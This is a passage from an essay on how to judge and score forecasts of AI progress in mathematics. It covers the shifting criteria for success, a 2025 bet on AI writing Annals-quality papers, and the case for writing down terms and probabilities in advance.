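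After the Riemann proof, some people probably raised their forecasts too much. Mowshowitz quotes a report that the prediction-market probability of someone resolving P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Moving from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 50% (even odds) requires a likelihood ratio of 19, meaning the Riemann proof would have to be 19 times as likely if P versus NP will be resolved by then as if it won't. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low.

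### Leap forecasts that failed or remain unmet

Outside mathematics, the bold forecasts have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September 2026. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site selects the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate isn't a fair measure of forecasters in general.

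Other forecasts are too vague to score. Greg Brockman, for example, forecast solutions to hard problems in coding, materials science and medicine. The most famous results of the following year were in mathematics, but we can't score his forecast without knowing what he would have counted as a hard problem.

Forecasting world events is a cleaner test, because nobody knows the answers in advance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs with ten professional human forecasters. The programs trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The latest gap is far too small to show that the humans are still better, but four of the ten professionals individually beat every program. As a team, the programs have therefore caught up with the humans but not passed them.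 Only later seasons can show whether AI will pull ahead or level off.

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, an essay written after the 2025 Olympiad, anticipated this uneven progress. It describes several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most office jobs, mainly because mathematics is easier to check. The essay's forecast looks good so far, but it can't help us choose between the leap forecast and the critics who stress missing rewards, because both predict the same pattern.

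The essay also defines a "vastly superhuman" model as one that can settle, within a couple of hours, any problem that a human mathematician could have solved in about ten years. Nobody has shown that current models can do this. OpenAI's October run produced results on only about 9% of its problems, though we don't know how many of the others a person could have solved in ten years.

Within mathematics, too, some forecasts of a leap have not yet come true. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. By December there was no clear example of a model building an important new theory. Daniel Litt had predicted in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged, meaning very uneven, for a long time. His prediction held at least until August, when he said in Be Giant's *Why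 this prof bet against AI's math skills* that models' high-quality work was still a "fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do. The October release then covered many more fields.

### How the criteria moved

Scott Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which people deny that AI will do something, then call it unimportant once AI does it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named solutions to Millennium problems as a reason to panic. He suggests imagining how we would have reacted in 2006 to this autumn's news. The exercise is useful, but it relies on remembering our old opinions accurately, which hindsight makes difficult.

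The objections changed during 2026. In May, Bloom wrote that a proof of the unit distance conjecture would have been "truly incredible", but that a counterexample was less surprising. After the Jacobian counterexample in July, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding comes down to knowing what to ask. When general proofs arrived in October, mathematicians pointed out that OpenAI had supplied the questions. After Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, critics objected that nobody understood the proof.

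Different people raised these objections, so the sequence doesn't show that any one of them changed position. Sometimes we also learn from a result that the old criterion was poor. Litt had assumed that a model able to write one paper for the *Annals of Mathematics* could write any of them, and he now says this was wrong. We can reasonably propose a better criterion after learning this, as long as we first record that the model met the old one.

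Supporters of AI can shift criteria too. In 2023 He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test, named after the mathematician Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must produce a conjecture without human steering, and the conjecture must be clear enough to state and hard enough for mathematicians to work on. He writes that no major conjecture from AI has passed, but he also suggests that several of the solutions of 2026 meet the test's conditions, apart from the joking requirement to make Birch happy. Counting those solutions would change the criterion, because the test requires an AI to produce a conjecture.

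The Riemann hypothesis is harder to dismiss as a criterion chosen afterwards. Yudkowsky says it was the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, and Williams notes that Bostrom used it as an example in 2014. But a warning sign of danger is not the same as a test of an AlphaZero-style leap. Williams also suggests that the intelligence needed to prove it may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

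### Writing the terms down first

The most carefully specified forecast of this period was a bet between Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu in March 2025. Litt staked $750 against $250, so he would break even on average if Besiroglu had a 25% chance of winning. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) sets out the terms. Besiroglu wins if, by March 2030, a model can write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals* in 2025, with no detailed mathematical guidance and up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt is the judge.

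Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying in February that he now expected to lose his bet. He conceded in August, after OpenAI's ten results, though he acknowledged that no model had yet met the terms. A strict scorer would therefore have kept the bet open. The Riemann proof wouldn't have settled it, because Alpöge gave Claude detailed guidance. The zero-free strip might settle it, if it cost less than $100,000 and Litt thought it good enough.

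Terms written in advance can also exclude results that should count. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the solution to a Millennium problem. That was a sensible guard against mistakes in 2024, but it means that a proof several Lean checkers have accepted doesn't count until a journal publishes it.

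To score a forecast, someone must also agree to run the test. In *Forward looking*, An predicted early in 2026 that by the end of the year AI systems would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs in ordinary language. The prediction is clear, but scoring it requires giving the same proofs to AI systems and a representative group of mathematicians.

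Both sides should write down their probabilities along with the terms of the forecast, so that a failure counts as well as a success. Suppose the question is whether, by the end of 2028, a model working without expert guidance will introduce a definition that ten independent research groups use to prove new theorems. If supporters of the leap hypothesis say 0.5 and critics say 0.05, a success would multiply the odds in favor of the hypothesis by 10. A failure would multiply them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, so someone who started at 2 to 1 would drop to roughly even odds. Supporters who wouldn't accept that drop should give a lower probability now.
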